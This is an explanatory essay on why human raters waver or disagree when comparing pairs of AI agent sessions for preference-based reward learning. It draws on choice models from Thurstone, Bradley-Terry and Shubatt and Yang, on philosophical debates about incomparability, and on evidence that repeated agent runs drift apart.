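A rater who relies on whichever feature two sessions share will tend to make the same mistake every time. Raters also waver, choosing one option today and the other tomorrow. Psychologists and economists have modelled wavering since the 1920s, and one recent model uses the features of two options to predict how much people will waver between them. The model does well with phone plans and lotteries, which come with a list of features, but Playhouse sessions don't come with one.

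### Errors that cancel

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed that a person's impression of an option varies around a fixed average from one occasion to the next. Someone comparing two options picks the one that makes the better impression at that moment. How often this goes wrong depends on how the errors in the two impressions combine. The variance of the difference between them is

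s1² + s2² − 2 × r × s1 × s2

Here s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the two errors (their typical size), and r is the correlation between them. If r is close to 1, the errors rise and fall together, so they mostly cancel when the person compares the two impressions.

Two tower sessions would probably have a high r. A rater who is too impressed by stacking will overrate both towers by a similar amount, so the choice between them won't change. If the same rater compares a tower with the cushion errand, they will overrate only the tower.

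Suppose that one option is better by 1 unit of utility, that the rater's impression of each option has a standard deviation of 1, and that the two impressions have a correlation of r. The rater then picks the better option with probability Φ(1 / √(2 − 2r)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve from Wilson and colleagues' model. This probability is 99% when r is 0.9, 84% when r is 0.5 and 76% when r is 0. The gap in utility and the rater's uncertainty about each option on its own are the same in all three cases.

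The Bradley-Terry model has no equivalent of r, so it predicts the same accuracy for all pairs with the same gap. Thurstone's formula allows accuracy to differ between these pairs, but it can't be used to tell which ones have a high r. To predict which comparisons will be hard, a researcher needs a way to tell this from the options themselves.

### Dividing the gap in value by a distance

Amos Tversky and Edward Russo argued in *Substitutability and Similarity in Binary Choices* (1969) that people find options harder to compare when they are less similar. The economists Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon used this idea in a general formula, which they call the moderate utility model:

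P(A over B) = F((U(A) − U(B)) / d(A, B))

F is any steadily rising curve that treats the two options symmetrically, so each is chosen half the time when their utilities are equal. The distance between the options is d, and the larger it is, the less a given lead in utility affects the choice. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) lists several older models as special cases, including the probit model, which is Thurstone's law with normally distributed errors. In the probit model, d is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors.

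In the first section's example, Bradley-Terry gave the better tower session a 73% chance against either the worse tower session or the cushion session. A rater might instead choose the better tower 90 times in 100 against the worse tower but only 60 times in 100 against the cushion, and split evenly between the worse tower and the cushion. No rule based on utilities alone can fit these figures, because the even split means the worse tower and the cushion have the same utility, so the better tower would have to win equally often against both. He and Natenzon's formula can fit them by placing the cushion further from the better tower than the worse tower is.

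The formula does rule out some patterns, because d has to behave like a distance, so the distance from A to C can't be more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Suppose that A is better than B, and B is better than C. A's lead over C is the sum of the two smaller leads, so the ratio of lead to distance for A and C is at least the lower of the ratios for the other two pairs. If a rater chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the rater must therefore choose A over C at least 70% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, that figure would have to be more than 80%.

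Whatever distances are used, the formula can't reproduce the circular preferences in Kivetz and Simonson's work, because it always predicts that people will choose the option with the higher utility more often. It describes how much people waver, but not how a shared feature can lead them to the wrong answer.

### A ratio for listed features

In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) proposed a way to calculate the distance from a list of features. Option x has a score x_k on each feature k, and its utility U(x) is the sum of these scores, each multiplied by the feature's weight b_k.

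Shubatt and Yang wanted a distance with two properties. For a given lead in utility, options should be easier to compare when they differ less feature by feature. A comparison should also be as easy as possible when one option is at least as good as the other on every feature, since there is then nothing to trade off. Economists call this dominance. Adding up the sizes of the weighted differences gives a distance with both properties, and the ease of a comparison then depends on the ratio

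|U(x) − U(y)| / Σ |b_k(x_k − y_k)|

The numerator and denominator add up the same differences, but advantages and disadvantages cancel only in the numerator. The ratio is 1 if one option has all the advantages, and it falls towards 0 as the two options' advantages come closer to balancing.

The first two pairs below are Shubatt and Yang's example, which has three features, each with a weight of 1. The third pair rearranges the numbers from the first so that one option is better on every feature.

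| Better option | Other option | Lead in utility | Distance | Ratio | Predicted choice of the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 7, 9) | (3, 15, 5) | 3 | 7 + 8 + 4 = 19 | 3/19 | 58% |
| (3, 14, 9) | (3, 15, 5) | 3 | 0 + 1 + 4 = 5 | 3/5 | 80% |
| (10, 15, 9) | (3, 7, 5) | 19 | 7 + 8 + 4 = 19 | 1 | 100% |

The last column comes from a function G, which turns the ratio r into the probability of choosing the better option:

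G(r) = (1 − κ) − (0.5 − κ)(1 − r)^γ

The number κ is how often people choose the wrong option even when the other dominates, and γ sets how the curve bends. With κ = 0 and γ = 1, the formula reduces to 0.5 + 0.5r, which is the better option's share of all the differences. In the first pair, the better option is ahead by 7 and 4 and behind by 8, so its share is 11 out of 19, or 58%. In the second, it is ahead by 4 and behind by 1, which is 4 out of 5, or 80%. The two-parameter curve that best fitted Shubatt and Yang's phone-plan data had κ = 0.09 and γ = 2.36, which would give 64%, 86% and 91% for the three pairs.

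Bradley-Terry would give the first two pairs the same probability, because the lead is 3 in both. The third pair is easy to compare even though its differences are as large as those in the first, because they all favour the same option. For example, if one agent built a good tower and answered every question correctly, while another built nothing and got every answer wrong, a rater wouldn't have to decide how many right answers a tower is worth. Under this model, dissimilarity makes a comparison harder only when some differences favour one option and some favour the other.

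The ratio is also 1 when one option is only slightly better on every feature, so it leaves out the difficulty of telling nearly identical options apart. Shubatt and Yang say their model suits cases where people can easily see which option is better on each feature. People can easily see which of two prices is lower, but they may find it harder to see which of two towers is less wobbly.

### Phone plans, lotteries and delayed payments

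In the October 2026 version of their paper, Shubatt and Yang report tests of the ratio on three kinds of choice. In the first experiment, 493 people chose phone plans for an imaginary customer. One example compares a plan that costs $17.58 a month, $2.14 per gigabyte and $179.28 a year for the device with one that costs $16.32, $2.92 and $207.36. Participants knew how much data the customer used, so one plan was always cheaper overall, and they could earn more by finding it. At 6 gigabytes a month, the first plan costs about $15 a year more in monthly fees but saves $84 on data and the device. The ratio is (84 − 15) / (84 + 15), or about 0.70.

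In the second experiment, 829 people chose between payments due on different dates. Participants in both experiments made 50 choices each. Ten of these repeated earlier problems, to measure how often people contradicted themselves. The two experiments produced more than 66,000 decisions. For lotteries, Shubatt and Yang used earlier data from Enke and Shubatt and from Peterson and colleagues, which covered nearly 10,000 problems and over a million decisions.

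People were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest. The table breaks the results down by type of choice, and its last two columns give the share of the variation in people's choices that each model explained. The equal-noise model uses the Bradley-Terry rule plus one number for people's overall consistency.

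| Type of choice | Contradictions at the highest ratios | Contradictions at the lowest ratios | Fall in response time from ratio 0 to ratio 1 | Variation explained with equal noise | Variation explained with the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | About 5% | Over 20% | 43% | 0.1% | 36% |
| Lotteries | 16% | Nearly 30% | 26% | 54% | 72% |
| Delayed payments | About 5% | About 20% | 14% | 76% | 89% |

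The lottery and payment rows test Bradley-Terry more fairly than the phone plan row does. The equal-noise model did so badly on phone plans partly because the gap in value varied little. In the problems with two features, the better plan was always worth either about $3.84 or about $5.76 more to the participant. This narrow range also makes it unlikely that people contradicted themselves only where less was at stake. Shubatt and Yang also controlled for the exact gap, and the link between the ratio and contradictions stayed the same.

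The ratio predicts averages much better than individual cases. It explained only 3% of the variation in whether a particular person contradicted themselves on a particular pair of phone plans, and 2% for payments. Much of that variation is chance, so no model could predict it well. "Relative thinking", in which people give less weight to a feature when the options differ widely on it, could also explain the phone-plan choices. A model of it explained 34% of the variation, and combining it with the ratio explained 42%.

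Participants also estimated how likely they were to be wrong. Their estimates rose as the trade-offs got harder, but by less than their actual error rate did. In Shubatt and Yang's linear fits to the phone-plan data, the error rate rises from 6% at a ratio of 1 to 32% at a ratio of 0, while participants' estimates rise only from 13% to 25%. Raters may similarly have some sense of which comparisons are hard for them but be too confident about the hardest ones.

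Two further tests compared the ratio's measure of distance with straight-line distance, which He and Natenzon used in an earlier model. Both versions fitted the phone-plan choices about equally well overall. But straight-line distance predicts more errors on some pairs where one plan dominates than on some where neither does. Shubatt and Yang found 12 pairs of the first type and 13 of the second. The error rate was 4.5% on the first type and 12.3% on the second, the opposite of the prediction.

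The other test merged two advantages into one of the same total size, which leaves the ratio unchanged. In 99 such tests, some of which merged disadvantages, only one result was clearly inconsistent with the model. On average, though, people chose the better plan slightly less often when its two advantages became one, and slightly more often when its two disadvantages did. They seem partly to count how many features favour each plan. A rater who counts might favour the cushion session because it contains more separate successes.

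### How other options and scales affect hard choices

Shubatt and Yang's model predicts that people who can't easily compare two options will draw on easier comparisons instead. Suppose that A and B are equally good but hard to compare, and that C is worse than both. If C resembles B, people can easily see that B is better than C, but they learn less about A, so they will tend to choose B over A. Marketing researchers have long observed this pattern and call it a decoy effect. Under this model, watching a bad tower could make raters who judge many sessions in a row more likely to choose a better tower over a cushion errand.

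Something similar can happen when people put a value on a single option. Most people prefer a 94% chance of $4.75 to a 19% chance of $23.50, yet they name a higher price for the riskier lottery. Shubatt and Yang argue that the riskier lottery is harder to compare with a sum of money, so people's prices for it drift towards the middle of the available range. They tested this with 151 people, some of whom valued lotteries like these in money, while others stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each lottery. Those using money valued the risky lotteries more highly, and those using chances valued the safe ones more highly. An experiment with delayed payments produced the same kind of switch.

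This is another reason to be careful about scoring sessions separately. If a rater can't tell where a session belongs on a 1-to-5 scale, the score may drift towards 3 regardless of the session's quality. But Shubatt and Yang studied prices and probabilities, and did not test this kind of rating scale.

### Do people waver, or do they disagree?

If 60% of raters choose the tower session, every rater might lean slightly towards it, or 60% might be certain they prefer the tower and 40% certain they prefer the cushion. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, argues that researchers who pool people's choices can mistake the second case, a difference in taste, for difficulty.

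Si reanalysed a 2018 experiment by John Clithero in which 31 people chose between every pair of 17 snacks. They chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. If everyone shared the same utilities and all comparisons were equally hard, they should have chosen KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time. One explanation is that KitKat is harder to compare with fruit snacks than with other chocolate. But the same percentages would also come from a population in which nobody wavers at all:

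- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks.
- 23% rank fruit snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's.
- 16% rank fruit snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat.
- 3% rank KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's.

Of the 680 possible sets of three snacks, 41.8% were inconsistent with everyone having the same utilities and all comparisons being equally hard. The moderate utility model reduced this to 10.7%. When Si instead allowed people to have different tastes and kept all comparisons equally hard, no set of three, four or five snacks was inconsistent. In another dataset, people judged which of two distorted images looked more like the original. Si reports that differences between people explained these judgments better than differences in difficulty did.

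The explanation that fitted the snack choices better was also more flexible, which makes the result less decisive. With three options, a mixture of tastes can produce two-thirds of all possible patterns of choice, while moderate utility can produce only half. Si points out that a mixture of tastes is more restrictive than weak utility, another model of difficulty, which drops the rule about indirect routes and allows three-quarters of the patterns. But He and Natenzon's model and Shubatt and Yang's both keep that rule.

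Si also proves that, with up to five options, any pooled choices that fit moderate utility also fit some mixture of tastes. So pooled votes on five or fewer sessions can't show whether raters found some pairs harder because of the distance between the sessions or wanted different things.

Shubatt and Yang avoid much of this problem by asking the same person the same question twice, because differences in taste between people can't directly explain why one person changes their answer. Participants also got their problems at random, so the hard problems didn't go to unusually inconsistent people. The phone-plan experiment is the most convincing, because everyone had the same goal and each problem had a correct answer.

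Tastes could still indirectly affect the lottery and payment results. Trade-offs leave more room for a person to be almost indifferent, and people waver more when they are. Shubatt and Yang controlled for the estimated gap in value, but they estimated it for an average person. When they repeated their analysis of errors with separate estimates for each person, the ratio still predicted errors. However, their figures for explained variation pool everyone's choices, so Si's objection applies more directly to those figures.

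A developer would need a different remedy for each explanation. If raters share a standard but waver, collecting more votes on a pair should eventually show which session is better. If half of them care about helpfulness and half about skill, more votes will only measure the split more precisely. Asking each rater about the same pair twice, some time apart, would help show which is happening.

### Sessions without a list of features

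To calculate the ratio for the tower and cushion sessions, someone would have to list their features and decide what each is worth. Suppose that the tower session gets its utility of 3 entirely from building. The cushion session gets 2 for fetching the cushion, 1 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one, which adds up to 2. The predicted chance of choosing the tower session, with κ = 0 and γ = 1, depends on how the list divides up these events:

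| Features on the list | Distance | Ratio | Predicted choice of the tower session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, fetching, right answers, wrong answers | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 1/7 | 57% |
| Building, fetching, answering | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 | 1/5 | 60% |
| Moving objects, right answers, wrong answers | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1/3 | 67% |
| Moving objects, answering | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | 100% |

The utilities are the same in every row, but the comparison goes from nearly a coin toss to a certainty. In the phone-plan experiment, the researchers wrote the features and showed everyone the same ones. Nobody has a list of features for a Playhouse session. Raters also have to rely on memory, while the phone-plan participants only had to read a few prices.

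The model predicts that raters will waver less over two towers than over the tower and the cushion, and this prediction doesn't depend on the exact list of features. If the alternative is a second tower session with a utility of 2, all from building, the better tower is ahead on the only feature that differs, so the ratio is 1 on any sensible list. DeepMind's team reported the same contrast from experience, but Shubatt and Yang did not test the model on recordings of behaviour.

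Researchers can also learn about distances from the choices themselves. As Si explains, He and Natenzon showed that researchers can use certain choices to infer which of two comparisons is harder. Suppose that a rater chooses A over B 90% of the time, A over C 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. Because the rater usually prefers B to C, the gap in utility between A and C must be larger than the gap between A and B. The rater still chooses A less often against C than against B, which can only mean that A and C are harder to compare. This method doesn't require a list of features, but it requires many repeated judgements from the same rater, because votes pooled across raters also reflect differences in taste.

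Moderate utility alone doesn't provide a way to predict the next comparison. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) considers how well a researcher can estimate choice probabilities for n options. Under the stricter rule that Bradley-Terry obeys, the unavoidable error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Under the looser rule behind moderate utility, the error never falls below a fixed amount, so the rule alone does "not permit meaningful estimation". A developer would need to know more about the distances between options, such as which features produce them.

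Another possibility is to ask people how different two things seem. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (Principi, 2026) infers a person's subjective distances between outcomes from how complex they find various lotteries. In this theory, the complexity of an even-odds lottery between two outcomes is half the distance between them. The theory concerns the complexity of a single lottery, not the difficulty of choosing between two, so it doesn't show that subjective distances would predict wavering.

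Developers could also record how long raters take and how confident they feel, since both were related to difficulty in Shubatt and Yang's experiments and neither requires a list of features. But developers can collect these measures only after a rater has made the comparison. Response time would also be harder to interpret for recordings, because a rater might take longer only because they watched both to the end.

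## Could it be that neither interaction is better?

A rater may hesitate over the tower and the cushion because one session is better but the difference is hard to see. The two sessions could also be equally good. Or they could be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. The models of wavering described so far rule out incomparable sessions, because they give every session a numerical utility, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

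Philosophers have debated for decades whether some things are incomparable, usually with careers or artists as examples. If two interactions really are incomparable, a developer can't find out which is better by training raters more carefully or collecting more votes, because neither is.

### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument for incomparability compares one option with a slightly improved version of the other. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, names it the small-improvement argument and traces it to a 1974 article by Ronald de Sousa. Applied to the Playhouse, it goes as follows:

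1. Neither the tower session nor the cushion session is better.
2. A third session is just like the tower session, except that the agent never knocks the stack over. It is better than the original tower session.
3. The improved tower session is still not better than the cushion session.
4. If the original tower session and the cushion session were equally good, anything better than the first would also be better than the second. The improved tower session would then beat the cushion session, which contradicts step 3.

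So neither original session is better, and they aren't equally good. Weight works differently. If two bags of sugar weigh exactly the same, adding one grain to either makes it heavier than the other.

Steps 1 and 3 rely on someone's judgement of a particular case. Chang also gives a more abstract version, about two very different careers. Suppose that one dollar of salary can never turn the first career from the worse one into the better one. The first career is worse after a large enough pay cut and better after a large enough pay rise, so at some salary in between it must be neither. The careers can't be equal at that salary, because then 50 cents less would make the first one worse and 50 cents more would make it better, and one dollar would have turned it from worse to better.

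### Perhaps the rater just can't tell

Some philosophers, such as Donald Regan, reply that always either one option is better or the two are equal, even if nobody can work out which. On this view, a rater isn't justified in asserting steps 1 and 3, and can only say "I don't know".

Thurstone's formula shows how easily a rater's errors could look like incomparability. Suppose the original tower session and the cushion session are exactly equal, the improvement to the tower session is worth 0.2 units of utility, and the rater's impression of each session has a standard deviation of 1. The two versions of the tower session are nearly identical, so suppose the rater's errors on them have a correlation of 0.99. The rater will then prefer the improved version to the original 92 times in 100. If the errors for the tower and cushion sessions are uncorrelated, the rater will prefer the improved tower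 session to the cushion session only 56 times in 100. The rater could easily conclude that the improvement makes no difference to this second comparison, even though it has made the tower session better.

Chang's best examples against this reply involve a person who seems to know everything relevant. Suppose you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea tastes better than the first tea but still not better than the coffee. It would be odd to insist that one drink tastes better to you but you can't tell. Jeff McMahan objected that your memory of the coffee may fade before you finish the tea, as had happened to him with whiskies. Chang answered with an example of two dresses seen side by side. A rater who watches two five-minute recordings in a row can't compare them side by side, so the memory of the first may fade before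 the second ends.

Raters are also rarely judging their own tastes. Whether an agent did what the setter wanted is partly a matter of fact, so a rater can get it wrong. For cases like this, Chang imagines a committee that studies the work of two philosophers at length and concludes that neither shows more talent. Chang argues that the committee has positive evidence for its verdict, and that anyone who calls the verdict a mistake has to explain why careful people keep making it. A rater who has seen each recording once has much weaker evidence that neither interaction is better.

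### Incomparable, on a par or vague?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh describe Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Raz accepted the argument's conclusion that the careers are incomparable.

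*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) argues that incomparability conflicts with an obvious principle: anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Suppose a long series of sessions alternates between towers and cushions, and each session is incomparable with the next, but both kinds slowly improve from dreadful to superb. The principle implies that two incomparable sessions are either both good or both not good. The first session isn't good, so the second isn't either, and so on up to the last, which is superb. To avoid this absurd result, someone who believes in incomparability must give up the principle or claim that the chain of incomparable neighbours always breaks somewhere. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) rejects Dorr and colleagues' arguments from this principle.

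Chang agrees with Raz that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, but reserves "incomparable" for options that stand in no positive relation at all. Chang thinks many hard cases involve a fourth relation, being "on a par". Chang's example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. An imagined series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, runs from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang assumes that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable but very different things incomparable. Each step back up the series is such a change, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

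This looks like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that "comparable" is vague in the same way as "heap", and that Chang's argument relies on this vagueness. Andersson (2016), in *Parity and comparability*, adds that Chang's assumption about small changes may presuppose her conclusion.

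Chang accepts that the assumption fails when a fixed rule decides the comparison. For instance, a developer might count one session as better only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Under this rule, a session with 10 points for skill and 9 for helpfulness is incomparable with one that has 9 for skill and 10 for helpfulness. But if the second session gains one point for skill, it counts as better.

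In a 2022 book edited by Andersson and Herlitz, John Broome argues that hard cases are vague. "Better" has borderline cases, just as "red" and "bald" do. It can be made precise in many ways, and the tower session may be better under some of them and the cushion session under others. It is then indeterminate which session is better, and step 1 of the small-improvement argument isn't definitely true.

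Broome supports this view with a story based on an example of Jean-Paul Sartre's. A student in wartime France must choose between looking after his mother and escaping to Britain to join the Free French Forces. He turns down a fairly safe route to Britain, then leaves the next day by a more dangerous one. Neither choice looks wrong by itself, but he ends up on a worse route than the one he turned down. If "better" is vague, Broome can explain what went wrong, because at least one of the two choices was a mistake however we make the word precise, even if there is no answer as to which. A rater could make the same mistake by choosing a tower session over a good cushion session, and later choosing a slightly worse cushion session over the same tower session. At least one of those labels would be wrong, but nobody could say which one to correct.

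Broome used to rely on a general principle about comparative words, but now concedes that it isn't always true. *Incommensurability as vagueness* (Elson, 2017) defends the same view of hard cases without relying on that principle.

Chang replies in the same book that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by deciding what to call it, but can't settle a hard comparison that way. If a teacher can't say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, declaring one the winner doesn't settle which is more beautiful. Dorr and colleagues, who also attribute hesitation to vagueness, think that earlier arguments like this one depend on a disputable account of vagueness.

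Philosophers haven't settled which explanation is right, but a developer may not need an answer. More votes could reveal the better session only if there is one and the raters don't know which it is. If the sessions are incomparable, on a par or a borderline case, neither is definitely better.

### Better in what respect?

Whether two options are comparable also depends on the question. Chang argues in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that one thing can be better than another only in some respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Two paintings may be incomparable in beauty even though one clearly has a higher market value.

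The question "Which session was better?" doesn't specify a covering consideration, so each rater has to supply one, as the selectors do in Walasek and Brown's example. "Which agent followed its instructions more accurately?" is more likely to have an answer. If only completed instructions count, the cushion agent did better. If partial success counts too, the developer still needs a rule for scoring a nearly finished tower.

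A question can also be too narrow. "Which agent answered questions more accurately?" doesn't apply to these sessions, because nobody asked the tower agent a question. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable and distinguishes them from incomparable ones. The number four and a dream are noncomparable in tastiness, since neither has a taste. A developer would need a separate answer option for questions that don't apply, because a rater who faces one isn't reporting a close or difficult contest.

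### Preferences with gaps

A related idea in economics is that a person's preferences can be incomplete. Standard utility theory assumes that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Robert Aumann dropped this completeness assumption in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). De Sousa first used the small-improvement argument against the same assumption.

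A rater's preferences may be incomplete even if one session really is better, because the rater may never have decided how much a tower matters compared with an errand. One way to represent such a rater is with several utility scales, only counting a preference where all of them agree:

| Session | Scale that favours skill | Scale that favours helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original tower | 3.0 | 2.0 |
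| Improved tower | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Cushion | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The improved tower ranks above the original on both scales, so the rater prefers it. The cushion session ranks above both towers on one scale and below both on the other, so the rater has no preference between it and either tower. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument.

Aumann showed that, under the other usual assumptions, a single utility scale can respect every preference a person has. But it also ranks pairs where the person has no preference. In the table, either column would correctly predict the rater's choice between the two towers, but their predictions about the cushion would be opposite. A reward model that gives each session one score has the same limitation.

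### What the answer buttons record

Suppose that raters always prefer the improved tower to the original, and see neither tower as better or worse than the cushion session. The dataset has an equal number of labels for each of the three pairs. What a Bradley-Terry model learns depends on how the developer records the verdict that neither is better:

| Recorded as | Improved tower over original | Improved tower over cushion | Cushion over original tower |
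|---|---|---|---|
| A tie, worth half a vote each | 82% | 68% | 68% |
| A forced choice, made at random | About 82% | About 68% | About 68% |
| A forced choice that always favours the cushion | Close to 100% | Close to 0% | Close to 100% |
| Nothing, because the developer discards the pair | Close to 100% | Unknown | Unknown |

The model treats a tie as equal utility. Raters tied the cushion session with each tower but preferred one tower to the other, so the session can't equal both, and the model places it halfway between them. The model then predicts a clear preference in the two comparisons where raters had none, and underestimates the one preference they all shared.

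Random forced choices have the same effect on average, but they leave no record that raters hesitated. If a pair has only one label, the model also treats that random choice as a full preference. In the third row, raters settle every hard case by counting completed instructions, so their labels agree perfectly and look like a strong preference for the cushion session.

Discarding the pairs avoids these false preferences, but leaves nothing in the data to connect the towers with the cushion. The reward model will still score all three sessions, and the gap between the towers' scores and the cushion's will depend on other comparisons and on how the network generalises.

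The labels are ambiguous. A rater might choose "tie" because two sessions are equally good, or because neither is better but they aren't equal, which the rater has no way to express. "Can't tell", which in 2017 mostly marked confusing clips, might now mean that the rater missed something, doesn't know how to weigh the tasks, or believes there is no ranking. Developers could offer separate buttons for "equally good", "I couldn't work out which is better" and "neither is better, but they aren't equal". Raters may struggle to use the last two consistently, because philosophers disagree about the difference.

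### Trying the argument on raters

Instead of asking raters to name the reason for their hesitation, a developer could run the small-improvement argument as an experiment:

1. Find a tower session and a cushion session that a rater calls a tie.
2. Make a slightly better copy of the tower session, and check that the same rater prefers it to the original. This is easy with a written conversation. In the Playhouse, it would mean editing the recording or staging the session again.
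3. Ask the rater to compare the improved copy with the cushion session. If the rater calls this a tie too, the tie labels probably didn't mean "equally good".
4. As a control, compare the improved copy with a different tower session that the rater had called equal to the original. If the improvement settles this comparison but not the one with the cushion, it wasn't simply too small to notice.

The experiment couldn't show whether the sessions were incomparable, on a par or a borderline case. It would also be hard to rule out that one session was better and the rater didn't know which. In the earlier calculation, the rater chose the improved tower over the cushion 56 times in 100, and a developer would need hundreds of repeated judgements to distinguish that reliably from an even split.

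But the developer could make the improvement larger until the rater preferred the tower, and then make the original tower worse until the rater preferred the cushion. The distance between those two points would show how large a difference in quality must be to affect the verdict. If the rater prefers the tower only when it has gained a whole object, and the cushion only when the tower has lost one, the developer can learn almost nothing from comparing a tower with this cushion session about whether the agent knocked the stack over.

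## Why do two interactions drift apart, and what does a verdict on them measure?

Raters can agree that one session went better, but their agreement doesn't show which agent behaved better. An agent may have the better session because it had an easier task, a more helpful person setting the task, or better luck. One remedy is to start both agents from the same point, as Wilson and colleagues did with their bicycle, so that raters compare two attempts at one task. But in a long interaction, the two agents may soon be doing different tasks.

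### Why a shared start is not enough

DeepMind's *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two objections to repeating an interaction: physical surroundings are hard to control, and long interactions can diverge anyway. The first objection doesn't apply in the Playhouse, where software can restore the room, but sessions there can still diverge.

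Setters are one cause of the drift, because they watched the solver to decide when to give the next instruction. Imagine a setter begins two sessions with a real instruction from DeepMind's data, "Take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub". The first agent does it at once, so the setter moves on to something harder. The second agent drops the roll, so the setter explains again and then asks for something simpler. Three minutes later, the agents have different tasks. Replaying a recorded setter would keep the instructions the same, but a recording can't answer an agent's question.

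The chance that two conversations have drifted apart can grow quickly with each turn. Suppose each turn keeps them on the same path with probability 0.8, and they never rejoin once they part. The chance that they are still together is 64% (0.8 × 0.8) after two turns, 33% after five and 11% after ten. With a probability of 0.95 per turn, the chance would be 60% after ten turns and 8% after 50. These probabilities are invented, and real conversations can rejoin by returning to an earlier topic.

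Runs of the same coding agent drift apart even without a human partner. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had 12 combinations of model, supporting software and settings each attempt the same 500 software repairs ten times. Two runs of the same agent on the same task typically produced their first different token within the first 1% of the run. Setting the models to always pick the most likely token delayed the split but didn't prevent it, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the computation.

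In one example, a model had to add a feature to a component called Paginator, and its two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first run, the model searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

Such differences often changed the result. With one set of supporting software, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. On about 37% of the tasks, then, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. A rater who sees one attempt from each of two equally good agents may therefore prefer the one that happened to succeed, even though the other could have succeeded on its next try.

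The first token where two interactions differ may not decide the result. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a different phrase in a chat may only change the wording, while in an agent it can change a database query. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) therefore compares web-browsing agents by the situations they reach, and looks for the last situation that a successful run and a failed run shared.

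*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) tested whether a single wrong action early in a run leads to failure, and found that it doesn't. Halfway through, failed runs had followed the standard sequence of actions about as closely as successful ones. They diverged later, as each departure from the sequence made the next one more likely. The calculation with 0.8 assumes that runs separate suddenly, but these seem to have drifted apart gradually.

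### What goes into the apparent quality of an episode?

A rater sees only how an episode turned out, which depends on more than the agent. One simple way to write this is:

apparent quality = conduct + task + partner's behaviour + luck

Conduct is how well the agent behaved in its circumstances, which is usually what a developer wants to know. The task term is lower for harder tasks. The partner term reflects things like how clearly the setter gave instructions. Luck covers other things outside the agent's control, such as an object rolling out of reach.

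Suppose that agent A has to make a row of yellow fruit, while agent B only has to put the tissue roll on the bathtub. Both tasks come from DeepMind's data, but the numbers are invented:

| | Agent A | Agent B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Task | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Partner's behaviour | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Luck | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Apparent quality | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 |

Agent A behaved better, but agent B's session looks better because its task was easier. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would choose B's session 73% of the time. They would be right that B's session was better, but a developer who rewarded B's behaviour over A's would reward the worse agent. Asking more raters about the same two recordings would only make the developer more confident in this mistake.

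If both agents had the same task, the −2 would disappear, agent A would lead by 1, and raters would choose A's session 73% of the time. The task and partner terms cancel only while the task stays the same and the partner behaves the same way towards both agents. Luck doesn't cancel, because each run has its own. If agent B had had the 0.5 of luck instead of agent A, the two sessions would have looked equally good even with the same task.

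Repeating the whole comparison many times can average out luck. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that a developer would typically need to run the full 500-task test about nine times per agent to reliably detect an improvement of two percentage points, and 36 times to detect one point. Randomly assigning tasks would average out differences in their difficulty in the same way.

In DeepMind's live tests, however, setters chose the tasks and gave somewhat easier ones to weaker agents. Running more such sessions won't remove the weaker agents' advantage, because they will keep getting easier tasks.

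The agent is also partly responsible for its partner's behaviour. If an agent asks a sensible question and the setter then gives a clearer instruction, the agent deserves some credit for the clarity. The formula has no rule for dividing that credit, so a developer would have to decide how much of it counts as conduct.

### Reward collected or opportunities missed?

Raters could make allowances for a hard task themselves, and two models of preference differ on whether they do. Under the partial-return model, which Christiano and colleagues used, people compare the total reward collected in each segment. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed that people instead compare regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available from where it started.

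If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is:

regret = V(start) − (reward collected + V(end))

V, the value of a situation, is the most reward anyone could collect from that point on. The regret model uses the Bradley-Terry rule, but replaces utility with regret and favours the segment with less regret.

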